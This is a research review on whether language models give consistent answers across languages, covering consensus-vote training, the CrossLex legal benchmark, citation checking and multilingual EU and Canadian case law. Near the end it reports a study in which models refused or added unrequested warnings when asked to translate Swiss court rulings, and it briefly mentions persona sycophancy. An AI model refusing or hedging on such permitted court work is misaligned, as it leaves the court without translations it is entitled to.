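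A softer vote recovered most of the loss. Instead of counting one vote per language, it adds up the probabilities that the languages give to each option. Like DCO, it therefore takes confidence into account, so one language that is nearly sure of A can outweigh two that lean slightly towards B. The full version makes three more changes:

- A language that is certain of its answer gets a weight near 1, and one that is guessing evenly gets a weight near 0.
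- The rejected answer is the language's own second choice instead of a random option.
- The method skips items on which the two leading options are less than 0.15 apart.

With this version, Llama's adherence was 48.2%, and its BLEnD scores were 67.9% for the training countries and 60.3% for the others. That recovers between two thirds and three quarters of each loss, without a significant change in kappa. The team didn't test which change was responsible. Weighting by certainty might also give English more influence, but the published breakdown of the consensus by country covers only the ordinary vote.

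A stricter vote, which required at least five of the eight languages to agree, didn't help. Kappa changed by 0.004 for Qwen, stayed the same for Llama, and fell by 0.081 for Gemma. The stricter rule also left more training items without a winner for all three models.

### The vote has no frame

The most important detail of C-3PO for the conditioned rule is that the model votes on questions with the countries removed, using prompts that contain no persona. The target is therefore V(x), the plain majority answer, not V(x, f). Personas appear only in the tests.

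In the snack example, the Arabic pair trains the model to prefer toast to jam sandwiches. But BLEnD links jam sandwiches to Algeria, the country the study associates with Arabic. If the prompt had included an Algerian persona, the same pair would have been a mistake.

Resck and colleagues write that when a prompt has no persona, adapting to its language is often appropriate, and that their findings don't argue for consistency there. But C-3PO trains on such prompts, and the gain of 0.07 to 0.10 measures how much less the answers to them vary. Some of the lost variation may have been useful. If most people who write to a chatbot in Greek live in Greece, toast was a good guess in Greek, even though it was a poor one in Arabic.

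Training also improved agreement between languages when the prompts contained personas, but it did not consistently bring the answers closer to what the persona called for. If the model learned to pay less attention to language in general, leaving more room for the persona, adherence to the persona should have risen too. It rose by 0.8 points for Qwen and fell for the other two models.

The team also checked whether the vote favors certain countries. Answers linked to the United States made up 14.3% of the consensus answers for Qwen and 17.3% for Gemma, compared with 10.2% and 13.6% of the original models' answers. These figures are not fully comparable, because the consensus answers come from the training questions and the original models' answers come from the test questions. In the trained models, no country's share moved by more than 1.2 points.

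That is reassuring about a general drift towards America, but the shares are pooled over all eight languages. If the trained model gave the American answer less often in English and more often in Arabic, the total could stay the same while users in both languages got worse answers. A breakdown by language would show whether this happened.

The paper ends by warning that someone could use consistency training to suppress legitimate cultural variation by imposing one culture's answers in every language. C-3PO takes its target from a vote among the model's own answers and doesn't treat English as the standard, but a developer could replace the vote with any target. Resck and colleagues recommend using such training only where an explicit persona defines the expected culture, and checking the distribution of countries before release. C-3PO's own training prompts don't meet the persona condition.

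### One vote per persona

A small change would make the training match the recommendation. For each persona f and question x, the model would answer in all eight languages with the persona in the prompt, and the consensus would be V(x, f). The training pairs would also include the persona. For the snack question, toast might be preferred to jam sandwiches in the Greek persona's pairs, and the reverse in the Algerian persona's.

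Such opposite pairs would teach the model to use the persona, since it has no other way to lower its training loss when two prompts differ only in the persona and have different preferred answers. C-3PO can't teach this because its data contains no such pairs.

The voting stage would need eight times as many answers, 89,216 (1,394 × 8 × 8) instead of 11,152. That is feasible for models of this size, since testing one method with all eight personas already takes 25,024 prompts.

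Shared errors are a bigger obstacle. Even Gemma matches the persona's country only 58% of the time. A vote among eight languages will remove many of its errors if they are scattered, with the Korean answer wrong on one question and the Greek answer wrong on another, but it will turn errors that are the same in every language into training targets. Researchers could check this before training by counting how often the winning answer for each persona is the one BLEnD links to that persona's country. If the winners match less often than the individual answers do, voting would reduce accuracy.

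Some answers shouldn't change with the persona. A week has seven days for both a Greek and an Algerian, but separate votes for each persona could produce different answers by accident. The rule that differences between frames need a reason would catch these cases, and a developer could leave them out of the training data.

### A comparison that nobody has made

No published study seems to have compared framed and unframed votes on culture, law or morals. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same set of questions, one on V(x) and the other on V(x, f), with the same number of training pairs. It would then measure agreement, adherence and knowledge with the frame in the prompt.

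It would also need questions whose right answer depends on the place. The paired questions in *MAPLE* would suit this, and the paper points out that testing one place at a time can't show whether a model changes its answer.

Several studies have made part of the comparison. *Cross-Lingual Consensus* ties each question to one country but compares its method only with randomly chosen targets, so its results don't show whether naming the country helped. Qi and colleagues asked questions whose answers depend on culture, but without naming a country. They describe their work as the first study of how consistency training affects such questions. On these questions, they tested DCO and a method that copies the English answers, but not CALM, the only method in their study that takes a vote.

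*When AI Speaks, Whose Values Does It Express?* (2026) uses prompts in English and in the local language, each with and without a stated country, and scores how individualist or collectivist the advice is. In all three models, stating a country shifted the scores towards collectivism by 0.5 to 1.2 standard deviations. These figures partly mix the effect of stating a country with differences between countries, because the English prompts without a country served only as an American baseline. The study compares individual answers and takes no vote.

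Not everyone would want a framed vote to succeed. One model followed the stated country whatever the language, and the paper calls this a form of sycophancy, meaning that the model tells users what their declared identity suggests they want to hear. Under the conditioned rule, the tester hopes for this behavior. Whether it is desirable depends mostly on the kind of question. A user who asks how Indonesians usually settle a family dispute should get an answer about Indonesia, but one who asks what she herself should do may not want advice based on the average Indonesian.

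On morals, *Training-Free Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models via Persona Disagreement* (2026) uses four personas per country, one for each of three age groups and one for the whole population, all built from World Values Survey averages. The personas capture some of the differences within a country that a single label hides, but not differences between languages.

Research on myths suggests that a vote may be the wrong way to combine languages. *Cultural Awareness is Represented but Not Decoded* (2026) asked open models about mythology in English and in the living language of each culture. Counting an item as known if the model got it right in either language raised the share of known items by 8 percentage points over the better of the two, a relative gain of 36%. Asking ten times in English didn't produce the same gain. The two languages contributed different knowledge, and a vote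 can discard a fact that the model knows in only one of them. But counting a fact as known when the model answers correctly in either language requires an answer key, which a developer training on a vote doesn't have.

Even a clean comparison of the two votes would measure only the answers, not how they affect people's decisions. Bui and colleagues point out that, in medicine, researchers have not tested whether patients make better decisions with answers that are the same in every language or with answers adapted to local practice.

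## CrossLex: the same facts under Chinese, Californian and German law

Disputes about legal questions usually have a final authority because governments publish their laws, whereas no official source lists the correct snack for an Algerian preschooler. *CrossLex*, a benchmark from August 2026, tests whether models can apply Chinese, Californian and German law to the same facts. It covers 55 issues in contract, consumer, criminal, family and labor law. For each issue, it gives the rule in each jurisdiction and the legal sources behind it.

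### A membership bought at 16

The paper's example is a 16-year-old who buys an online membership. Under Chinese law, the contract may be valid only if the teenager's guardian ratifies it. Under Californian law, the teenager may be able to void it. Under German law, the contract may need a legal representative's consent before the purchase or approval afterwards. Roughly, the parents decide in China and Germany, and the teenager decides in California. The table applies these rules to two situations and ignores the exceptions.

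| Situation | China | California | Germany |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parents approve, but the teenager wants to get out | Contract binds | Teenager can cancel | Contract binds |
| The parents refuse, but the teenager wants to keep it | No valid contract | Contract stands | No valid contract |

A plain vote on the first situation would give a Californian teenager the wrong answer, that she can't cancel. CrossLex's records supply the outside reason needed to justify different answers between frames, and they also show where answers should match. For example, a model that lets the German teenager cancel but not the Chinese one has made a mistake, because the answer is the same under both laws.

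### Three tasks

To build the questions, the team varied the details of each issue. This gave seven sets of facts per issue, or 385 in total, none of which names a country. The model Qwen3.6-Plus turned them into questions with plausible wrong options, some of which assign one country's rule to another. After other models had filtered the questions and legally trained reviewers had checked them, 6,149 remained. They fall into three tasks:

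- In the single-jurisdiction task, the question names one legal system and the model picks the right conclusion under it.
- In the combination task, each option gives conclusions for China, California and Germany together, and the model picks the option with all three right.
- In the matching task, the model gets a pool of conclusions and assigns one to each jurisdiction.

A model can often solve the combination task by elimination. For example, if the Californian teenager can cancel in only one of four options, a model can choose correctly using California's rule alone. Elimination is harder in the matching task, because the model has to place every conclusion itself.

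The team tested 17 models on a fifth of the questions. The table gives accuracy and citation scores for four of them, in percent.

| Model | Accuracy, single | Accuracy, combination | Accuracy, matching | Citations, single | Citations, combination | Citations, matching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 | 99.6 | 98.1 | 43.7 | 60.0 | 39.3 | 18.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 98.3 | 98.7 | 86.9 | 60.6 | 52.1 | 51.5 |
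| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 100.0 | 99.1 | 40.5 | 46.1 | 49.7 | 24.4 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96.1 | 97.0 | 27.6 | 52.2 | 29.7 | 25.8 |

Small gaps in the first column mean little. The percentages are consistent with a test of 77 questions per jurisdiction, so only three questions would separate GPT-5.6 from Claude.

The citation score is an F1 score, which combines the share of the model's citations that are in the answer key with the share of the key's legal sources that the model cited. If the key lists two provisions and the model cites one of them plus an irrelevant one, both shares are 50% and so is the score. No model scored above 67.9% in any task. Some of the shortfall may come from citations to provisions that support the answer but aren't in the key, but a model that picks the right conclusion almost every time still often fails to cite the law behind it.

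### What the matching scores measure

The developers conclude that models can learn each rule and still attribute it to the wrong legal system. The results for GPT-5.6 and Gemini don't fit that explanation well.

The paper also reports how often each model was right for each jurisdiction. GPT-5.6 was right for China on 47.6% of the questions, for California on 46.6% and for Germany on 50.7%, and it got all three right on 43.7%. If these figures all cover the same questions, it got all three wrong on at least 42.5%. The three jurisdiction shares add up to 144.9 points, and the questions with three right answers account for 3 × 43.7 = 131.1 of them. The remaining 13.8 points mean that at most 13.8% of the questions had one or two right answers, so at least 100 − 43.7 − 13.8 = 42.5% had none. For Gemini the minimum is 48.0%.

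A model that confuses two legal systems should swap two conclusions and get the remaining one right. GPT-5.6 instead got nearly everything right or nearly everything wrong. Llama 3.3 70B, a much older model, placed California's conclusion correctly 77.8% of the time, far more often than GPT-5.6, even though GPT-5.6 had answered every Californian question correctly in the single-jurisdiction task. GPT-5.6 would produce this pattern if it misunderstood the instructions or laid out its answers in a way the scoring program couldn't read.

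The low scores are even stranger given how the team filtered the questions. GPT-5.5, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Pro answered each candidate question without seeing the expected answer, and the team kept a question only if all three agreed on the answer and cited suitable sources. GPT-5.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are newer versions of two of these models, yet they failed more than half of the matching questions. The newer versions are unlikely to know that much less law, so the cause is more likely a difference in the prompt or the scoring.

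The same filter inflates the high scores. Questions on which the three models disagreed were probably the hard ones, and the team rejected them or sent them back for rewriting. GPT-5.6's score of 99.6% on the remaining questions is therefore weak evidence that it would get 99.6% of ordinary legal questions right. Every task also lists the correct conclusion among its options, and a teenager typing her own question wouldn't supply such a list.

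Claude's results look more like a real difficulty with handling several legal systems at once. Its accuracy fell from 98.7% in the single-jurisdiction task to 91.8% in the matching task for China, from 98.7% to 95.3% for California and from 97.4% to 95.5% for Germany. These losses of two to seven points are much smaller than GPT-5.6's and are probably a better estimate of how much accuracy falls when jurisdictions are combined. Other models lost more on some legal systems than on others. Qwen3.7-Max fell from 100% to 79.5% on Chinese law but didn't get worse on German law, and the paper doesn't explain why.

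Even Claude's losses may come partly from the format, since the matching task changes both the number of jurisdictions and the way the model answers. A test could separate the two by keeping the pool of conclusions but asking about one jurisdiction per prompt. Accuracy would recover if the extra jurisdictions caused the losses and stay low if the format did.

### One prompt per jurisdiction

The conditioned rule already requires a separate prompt for each jurisdiction, and these results suggest that this is the safer choice. All 17 models scored higher on the single-jurisdiction task than on the matching task, though the advantage of separate prompts looks smaller than the headline scores imply. With separate prompts, a badly formatted reply also spoils only one answer instead of three.

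Evidence from the United States is less favorable. In *AI for Statutory Simplification*, Hariri and Ho (2025) built the benchmark LaborBench from a 200-page comparison of state unemployment insurance laws, which lawyers at the U.S. Department of Labor update every year. Each question has a blank for a state's name, so every prompt concerns one jurisdiction. The best of five models reached an accuracy of only 0.68, even with a search system that supplied relevant statutory passages. The models are older than those in CrossLex, but LaborBench did not use a panel of models to remove hard questions.

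Afane, Hariri and colleagues (2026) came closer to comparing the two designs in *Benchmarking Legal RAG*. They tested Lexis+ AI, a commercial tool that lets a lawyer choose up to three states or survey all of them at once. The two modes sometimes gave different answers, but their overall accuracy was comparable. This suggests that separate prompts may not help much, but it isn't decisive, because LexisNexis publishes few technical details and the tool may search the states one by one even in a full survey. The tool also answered only 64% of the yes-or-no questions correctly, so its accuracy may have had little room to fall in a full survey.

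### The half that CrossLex leaves out

In the notation a(x, f, l), CrossLex varies the frame f but not the language l. Its legal sources are in Chinese, English and German, and the paper classes the benchmark as multilingual, but no experiment puts the same question to a model in several languages. CrossLex therefore tests only half of the conditioned rule, namely whether a model gives California and Germany different answers when the law differs. It can't show whether the model gives the same answer about Germany in German and in Chinese.

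Other legal benchmarks change the language without holding the law fixed. *Multi-Legal-Bench* (Ovcharov, 2026) uses court decisions from six countries, so the country and the language change together. If a model does worse on one country's decisions, the scores can't show whether it doesn't know the law or struggles with the language. *Evaluating the Limits of Large Language Models in Multilingual Legal Reasoning* (2025) reports accuracy often below 50% on LEXam, a multilingual set of law exam questions. According to CrossLex's comparison of benchmarks, neither LEXam nor Multi-Legal-Bench tests the same facts under different legal systems.

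The missing half would take few prompts to add. The single-jurisdiction test appears to have 231 questions, so asking them in Chinese, English and German would take 693 prompts. Every question names its jurisdiction, so the model wouldn't have to guess the country from the language, a step that Wang and Suresh found chatbots get wrong.

As with the whisky questions, each prompt would need several runs. Blair-Stanek and Van Durme (2025), in *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions*, gave leading models 500 hard questions from real disputes and asked which party should win. The models sometimes picked different winners when asked the same question again, even with randomness set as low as possible. The models tested, such as GPT-4o, are now old, but if a model gives different answers to the same question in German, a single difference between its German and Chinese answers doesn't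 show that the language caused it.

### Los Angeles, London and Sydney

A model can answer for the place named in the prompt and still know one place's law much better than another's. In *Place Matters*, Curran, Sporne and colleagues (2025) took 100 problems that people had posted on Reddit about housing, work, family, crime and traffic. They removed clues to the country and asked GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro about each problem as if it had happened in Los Angeles, London or Sydney. The prompts were all in English, and for each problem only the named city changed.

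Each model had to answer the question, cite a specific provision and summarize it. Two lawyers then looked up the provisions and compared them with the summaries. The table shows the share of the 900 responses with an error of any kind and the share with a major one.

| Place | Any error | Major error |
|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles | 45% | 24% |
| London | 55% | 37% |
| Sydney | 61% | 46% |

These errors are in the legal references, and the advice itself can still be correct. One model correctly said that a Californian landlord must return a deposit within 21 days but cited the neighboring subsection, which the lawyers counted as a minor error. In an example of a major error, a model was asked about a defendant who flees before trial in Sydney. It cited a provision on parole and summarized it as a rule about arrest warrants. Only 0.5% of the responses cited a law that doesn't exist.

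In Sydney, the error rate varied with the law cited. The models were wrong all 32 times they cited the state's Residential Tenancies Act, and 39.4% of the time when they cited the Fair Work Act, which applies across Australia. Curran and colleagues suspect that the models have seen less text about the laws of smaller jurisdictions, since New South Wales has about 8 million people and California 39 million. London doesn't fit this explanation, because England has more people than California. How a place organizes its law may also matter. California puts much of its law into a few large codes, and the models cited 37 different laws for Los Angeles and 78 for London.

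A tester who combines answers by frame should therefore trust a unanimous verdict for Sydney less than one for Los Angeles. A fair audit has to report error rates for each frame, because an average over all frames would hide the errors that affect a tenant in Sydney.

Curran and colleagues also ran every prompt ten times and kept the most common response. Responses that recurred more often contained fewer errors, with a rank correlation of −0.89 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). This supports treating agreement as a sign of accuracy. However, the reported significance levels suggest that the calculation used about ten averages, one for each number of repetitions, rather than hundreds of individual responses. A correlation between averages can be very high even when repetition is a poor guide to the accuracy of any single response.

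### Checking the sources

Comparing answers across languages can't reveal an error they all share, but checking the cited source can. The whisky model answered in all three languages that a 19-year-old may buy whisky in Japan. If the tester asks for the legal source and the model cites Japan's drinking law, the tester will find an age limit of 20, which contradicts the answer. If the model cites the law on adulthood, the tester will find an age of 18 but nothing about alcohol, so the law doesn't support the answer.

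*Who Checks the Citations?* (Liu, Stammbach and Henderson, 2026) gives figures for how often a language model's answers can agree and still be wrong. The researchers took 300 statements by language models about what an American court had decided. The source dataset had labeled a statement as sound if two answers from the model were consistent with each other, and 115 passed. The researchers checked all 300 in Westlaw, a commercial database of court decisions, and confirmed only 42, so at least 73 of the 115 consistent answers were wrong. The models were old, comparing two answers is a weak test, and the sample deliberately included as many consistent answers as possible.

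To check a source, the tester has to establish that it exists, belongs to the law of the stated frame, supports the claim, and is still in force. Databases are good at confirming that a source exists. Models have more trouble distinguishing a source that supports the claim from one that is only relevant to it. In *Is this Citation on Point?*, Verma (2026) altered real citations in American court documents and asked 14 model configurations whether the cited text supported the claim. When Verma substituted an unrelated case, the models detected the error 93% to 100% of the time. When Verma changed only the page number, they detected 37% to 61% of the errors in court opinions and 52% to 83% of those in lawyers' briefs.

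In one example, the page described competition among casinos in Atlantic City, but GPT-5 wrote that it explicitly stated a rule about reading statements in context. GPT-5 invented a justification like this for about two thirds of the errors it missed. Asking the models to check the page itself helped, but they then rejected more valid citations. Many of the altered citations came with a quotation. In 92% of those that GPT-5 missed, the quoted words were not on the page, so a simple text search could have flagged the error.

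The mistake about Japanese adulthood is more like citing the wrong page than citing the wrong case. The law cited is a real Japanese law about age limits, so a model that checks only the topic might accept it. A lawyer or tester who has the text is more reliable, at least for the highest-stakes answers.

Checking also depends on access to the law. Liu, Stammbach and Henderson gave models search tools and asked them to find errors planted in excerpts from legal briefs. GPT-5 found 84.4% of the errors, but only 40.8% of the passages it flagged were wrong. Part of the problem was that the free database CourtListener lacks some decisions and many page numbers. Gemini 2.5 Flash flagged 65.9% of the genuine citations it couldn't find there as false, and GPT-5 flagged 25.0%. Canada has a free database with nearly complete coverage of decisions since 2001, so the same check would be easier for Canadian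 law. When a frame's law is hard to find online, models may know it less well and testers may have more trouble catching their mistakes.

Reading two sources side by side can show that a difference between frames isn't real. Hariri and Ho report that Gemini gave the threshold for counting as an employer as 20 days under Colorado law and 20 weeks under federal law. The two statutes use almost the same words, and both refer to 20 days, each day in a different week.

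Reading the statutes can reveal errors in the answer key. Afane and colleagues tested STARA, a research tool that searches whole state codes, and it initially agreed with the Labor Department's answers on 83% of the LaborBench questions. They then read the statutes behind the apparent errors and found that the government lawyers had missed provisions, including self-employment programs or authorizing laws in five states. Correcting the answer key raised STARA's accuracy to 92%. The researchers reviewed only STARA's disputed answers this closely, so the 92% isn't comparable with the commercial tools' scores.

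Citations could also be used as another agreement test for the conditioned rule. CrossLex converts references into standard identifiers, so a tester could compare the provisions a model cites for Germany when asked in German and in Chinese. Differences would be common, and many would be harmless. In Curran and colleagues' study, the three models named the same law for a problem and place about 40% of the time and the same provision 8% of the time. The comparison would be most useful for choosing which unanimous answers to look up first.

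## One law written in several official languages

In CrossLex the correct answer changes with the country because each country has its own law. European Union law, by contrast, is a single body of law written in 24 official languages. Lawyers call these versions equally authentic, meaning that each is the law itself, not a translation of a master text. Canada's federal statutes have the same status in English and French, and Switzerland's in German, French and Italian. Because the law is the same in every language, there is only one frame, and a verdict that changes with the language of the question must be wrong in at least one language.

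Schilling's *Beyond Multilingualism* (2010) describes it as "quite common" for the language versions of one EU law to differ in meaning when read separately, for reasons that include translators' slips and politicians' ruses. A model can therefore read the German text correctly and still get the law wrong. Courts have dealt with such differences since the 1960s.

### Erich Stauder's butter

In February 1969 the European Commission decided to reduce a butter surplus by letting member states sell butter cheaply to people on certain welfare benefits. To keep others from buying it, Article 4 of the decision required buyers to hand over a coupon. The decision was written in the four official languages of the time, and the versions described the coupon differently.

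| Version | Wording | Literal meaning | Must the coupon name the buyer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| German | auf ihren Namen ausgestellter Gutschein | coupon issued in their names | Yes |
| Dutch | op naam gestelde bon | coupon made out by name | Yes |
| French | bon individualisé | individualized coupon | No |
| Italian | buono individualizzato | individualized coupon | No |

Germany issued cards with a stub for the holder's name and address, and shops could accept only coupons still attached to the stub. Erich Stauder, who received benefits for people disabled in the war, didn't think he should have to reveal his name to a shopkeeper, and he sued the city of Ulm. The administrative court in Stuttgart asked the European Court of Justice whether such a rule was compatible with the general principles of Community law. Lawyers mostly remember *Judgment of the Court of Justice, Stauder, Case 29/69*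 (1969) for what it says about fundamental rights, but the judges first had to work out what Article 4 required.

They held that no version could be read in isolation. They interpreted the decision by its authors' real intention and its aim, in the light of all four versions. The most liberal reading had to prevail if it was enough to achieve the aim, and the authors could not have meant to impose stricter duties in some countries than in others. The Commission had mentioned numbering the coupons as one way to trace who had received the butter, though it also defended using names, which make identification easier and deter abuse.

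The drafting history supported this reading. The Commission's first draft tied the coupon to a card showing the buyer's identity. A reviewing committee removed those words, but nobody made the matching change in the German and Dutch texts. The Commission corrected both in July 1969 and backdated the correction to February. The court ruled that the coupon had to identify the buyer, but that states could choose whether to do so by name.

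A vote among the four versions would have tied two to two, and C-3PO discards ties, so it would have returned no verdict. The votes also weren't independent, because the German and Dutch wordings came from the same oversight. If the Italian text had contained that oversight too, the vote would have been three to one for names, and the correct answer would still have been no.

The ruling also shows that a tester must state the legal frame precisely. EU law didn't require a name on the coupon, but the German rules of March 1969 did, and the ruling left Germany free to keep that requirement. A prompt that asks only whether a pensioner in Ulm must show his name doesn't distinguish between the two.

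### A seven-to-two majority that lost

In *The Queen v Commissioners of Customs and Excise, ex parte EMU Tabac* (1998), the European Court of Justice considered whether British duty was due on cigarettes bought in Luxembourg for smokers in the United Kingdom. A British company, The Man in Black, took the smokers' orders, bought the cigarettes from its sister company in Luxembourg and hired a carrier to bring them over. Tobacco duty was lower in Luxembourg, so the cigarettes could cost up to 40% less. In 1995, customs officers at Dover detained some of the goods and demanded British duty.

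Article 8 of the directive taxes goods in the country of purchase if private individuals acquire them for their own use and the goods are "transported by them". The companies argued that a person who acts through an agent acts himself. They pointed out that the English, French, Italian, Spanish, German, Dutch and Portuguese versions didn't rule out an agent. They accepted that the Danish and Greek versions did, but wanted the court to disregard those two, because Denmark and Greece had only 5% of the Community's population and few people elsewhere understood their languages.

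The judges refused, holding that all versions have the same weight, whatever the number of speakers. They also relied on the structure of the directive, since other articles expressly mentioned third parties when the legislature wanted the rules to cover them, and no version of Article 8 did so. The smokers therefore owed British duty in principle, though the court found that the sale fell under a different article, which makes the seller liable for the duty and provides for a refund of the Luxembourg duty.

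A vote might not have got this wrong, because the result depends on which answers are allowed. If each version must be counted as yes or no on whether the buyer may use an agent, the companies' count gives yes by seven to two. But those seven versions don't mention agents. If "the text doesn't settle it" is also allowed, they become abstentions and only the Danish and Greek versions count, giving no by two to nothing. The court made much the same point when it observed that the versions conflicted only under the companies' reading, since all nine were compatible with requiring the buyer to transport the goods personally.

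An alternative to counting is to give clear versions more weight, as the softer variant of C-3PO does with languages in which the model is more certain. That would have worked in *EMU Tabac* but failed in *Stauder*, where the Court followed the vaguer French and Italian wordings over the precise German and Dutch ones.

*The Multilingualism Paradox in EU Law* (van der Jeught, 2025) describes other cases. In the first, *Van der Vecht*, a Dutch employee had an accident on the bus to his workplace in Belgium, and only the Dutch version of the law suggested that Dutch insurance didn't cover him. In *Endendijk*, a Dutch farmer tethered his calves with rope. The Dutch version of the rules mentioned chains, while the German, English, French and Italian versions used broader words for a tether.

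| Case | Question | Versions for and against | Majority | Court |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Van der Vecht* (1967) | Does Dutch insurance cover the worker? | 3 to 1 | Yes | Yes |
| *Stauder* (1969) | Must the coupon name the buyer? | 2 to 2 | Tie | No |
| *EMU Tabac* (1998) | May the buyer use an agent? | 7 to 2, as the companies counted | Yes | No |
| *Endendijk* (2008) | Is a calf on a rope tethered? | 4 to 1, among the versions compared | Yes | Yes |

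The court sided with the majority of language versions in two cases and against it in one, and in the other the versions were evenly split. These are well-known disputes, so the table can't show how often the majority is right in general. It does show that the court can side with the larger group without having counted. In *Endendijk* the judges also relied on the aim of the rules, since a calf can't move freely whether it is tied with a rope or a chain. Van der Jeught writes that the weight of wording and purpose varies from case to case, though some scholars consider purpose the dominant method.

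### Comparing versions to find doubt

A country's highest court must normally send questions about EU law to the European Court of Justice, but it may decide a question itself if the answer is obvious. *Srl CILFIT v Ministero Della Sanita* (1982) allows this only if the judges are sure that courts in other EU countries would find the answer just as obvious. The judgment adds that interpreting an EU rule involves comparing its language versions, so the comparison also helps determine whether a national court must refer a question.

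EU law has a rule that closely resembles a within-frame agreement test. A judge in Rome has to consider whether a judge in Copenhagen, reading the same rule in Danish, would give the same answer. If there is doubt, the court in Rome refers the question to judges who can study the purpose and history of the rule, rather than taking the most common answer.

Hardly any court could do this in 24 languages. In its 2021 *Consorzio* judgment, the Court of Justice accepted that national judges needn't examine every language version, but they must take into account the differences they know of, especially those the parties have pointed out. Van der Jeught expects many differences to go unnoticed, because national judges work mostly in their own language. He suggests AI could help find them while a law is still in draft, and thinks it would probably have caught the Dutch chains. He also warns that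 machine translation may create versions that look alike but hide a difference.

*CILFIT* also warns that a legal term may have a different meaning in EU law than in national law, even when all the language versions match. A model might give a word in an EU rule its German civil-law meaning when asked in German and its French meaning when asked in French. The tester would see a within-frame disagreement even though every version is a perfect translation.

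### Shared meaning in Canada

Canadian courts have only two versions to compare, so any conflict is one against one. They look for a meaning that both versions share. The Supreme Court of Canada set out the steps for finding it in *R. v. Daoust* (2004), in which the staff of a second-hand shop were charged with laundering the proceeds of crime after buying goods that an undercover officer had hinted were stolen. The English version of the offence listed several acts and ended with "otherwise deals with", which could cover buying. The French version had no such catch-all, and none of the acts it listed covered buying.

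If one version is ambiguous and the other is plain, the shared meaning is the plain one. If one version is broader than the other, the shared meaning is normally the narrower one. Judges then check whether that meaning fits what Parliament intended, and can reject it if it doesn't. In *Daoust* the narrower French meaning prevailed, and the buyers were not guilty of laundering.

If E is the set of acts that the English version covers and F the set that the French version covers, the starting point is their overlap, E ∩ F. In *EMU Tabac*, this gives the European court's answer, since a smoker who carries his own cigarettes satisfies all nine versions. In *Stauder*, it gives the opposite of the court's answer. The overlap includes only the coupon with a name, which satisfies all four versions, because a numbered coupon satisfies only the French and Italian. Only the check against the drafters'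 intention would have corrected this result. So neither the majority of versions nor their overlap is a safe rule unless the law's purpose is also considered.

### When the reader's own version was wrong

A single correct reading can be hard on people who relied on a faulty version. Endendijk had committed a criminal offence even though he had used no chain. The Dutch court imposed no fine, partly because his case had clarified the law. Legislators took seven years to correct the Dutch text. Van der Jeught argues that courts shouldn't enforce a criminal rule against someone whose own language version was wrong or ambiguous, unless that person acted in bad faith.

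The court is stricter with the authorities when a law has no official version in the local language. In *Skoma-Lux*, a Czech wine importer had broken an EU regulation before its official publication in Czech, and customs officers later fined the company. The court held that the authorities couldn't enforce a regulation unpublished in Czech against individuals in the Czech Republic, even if the importer knew the rules from another source.

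The prompt language is not relevant in either case. A Czech importer who asks about the fine in English should get the same answer as one who asks in Czech, because the answer depends on the country, the date and what the authorities had published, all of which the tester can put in the frame. *Endendijk* still shows where disagreement between languages can come from. Anyone training a model before 2015 would have given it an official Dutch text about chains and an official English one about tethers.

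### What tests of AI models have measured

No one seems to have published a test of how often a model's verdicts match when it is asked the same question of Swiss, EU or Canadian law in two or more official languages, though several tests come close.

*LEXAM* (Fan, Ni et al., 2025) contains 7,537 questions in English and German from 340 University of Zurich exams on Swiss, European and international law. Both large and small models scored higher on the English questions than on the German ones, in essays and in multiple-choice questions with 16 options. But the English and German questions come from different exams, and the models also did worse on Swiss law than on international law. If more of the German exams cover Swiss law, as one would expect in Zurich, the gap may reflect the subject as much as the language.

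The essay scores are also difficult to interpret because the three AI models that graded them assessed the whole argument. A German essay might score lower than an English one for clumsy reasoning even if both reached the same conclusion. Multiple-choice answers come closer to showing the conclusion alone. Fan and colleagues chose not to translate the questions because translation can change the meaning of a legal term.

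Older Swiss data have a similar limit. *One Law, Many Languages* (Stern, Vishvaksenan and colleagues, 2023) presents several hundred thousand court rulings, including about 160,000 in German, 128,000 in French and 41,000 in Italian for predicting judgments. Each ruling normally exists only in the language of its proceedings, so a model's German and French scores come from different disputes.

One recent study did hold the content fixed while changing the language, but it measured refusals and warnings. The Swiss Federal Supreme Court runs small models on its own computers to draft translations and summaries. For *Measuring & Mitigating Over-Alignment for LLMs in Multilingual Criminal Law Courts* (2026), Wuhrmann, Stein and colleagues, one of whom works at the court, selected 100 of the most disturbing passages from its criminal rulings, most of them about sexual offenses or the abuse of minors.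 They prepared each passage in German, French, Italian and English and asked five open-weight models to translate or summarize it. The table shows the percentage of translation requests that three of the models refused or answered with an unrequested warning, by output language.

| Model and behavior | German | French | Italian | English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B, refusal | 1.9 | 13.6 | 4.6 | 5.4 |
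| Llama 3.3 70B, warning | 11.7 | 8.7 | 4.5 | 12.8 |
| Apertus 70B, warning | 3.9 | 5.7 | 2.3 | 20.4 |
| Gemma 4 31B, warning | 21.4 | 23.4 | 20.2 | 41.2 |

GPT-OSS 20B refused 4.4% to 9.0% of the translations, depending on the language, and Qwen3 32B neither refused nor added warnings. Llama and GPT-OSS were more likely to refuse when the instruction was in the language of the passage than in the language of the requested output. Every version except the original was a machine translation, so some of the differences may come from the translated passages.

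Refusals would distort a vote, even though a refusal isn't a legal verdict and a warning attached to a correct translation doesn't change the law. If Llama refused legal questions about such cases at these rates in German, French and Italian, between 13.6% and 1.9 + 13.6 + 4.6 = 20.1% of the questions would lack at least one of the three verdicts, most often the French one. An auditor who drops the refusals would judge the model's consistency largely on German and Italian in the cases where French speakers get no answer.

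### A test that would measure agreement

The missing test would start with questions that have a yes-or-no answer under one law, such as whether a Swiss tenant may withhold rent while the heating is broken. The prompt would name the law and the date. For each language, a lawyer who works in it would check the translated facts. The law wouldn't need translating because official versions exist.

For Swiss law, the tester would ask each question in German, French and Italian. In each language, the model would get the statute in German, French or Italian, or not at all. That makes 3 × 4 = 12 prompts per question. With five runs per prompt, 200 questions would require 12,000 answers. Varying the language of the question and the statute separately helps to find the cause of a disagreement between answers.

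| What changes the verdict | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Running the same prompt again | Randomness in the model | More runs and a vote |
| The language of the question, with the same statute text | The model handles the languages differently | Correct the model; a vote may help meanwhile |
| The version of the statute, with the question in the same language | The official versions diverge, or the model misreads one | Read the versions together and look at purpose |

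A vote among the model's answers is useful in the first row and sometimes in the second, because in those cases the answers are noisy attempts at the same reading. A vote has no special authority in the third row, where the courts would look to the scheme and history of the law.

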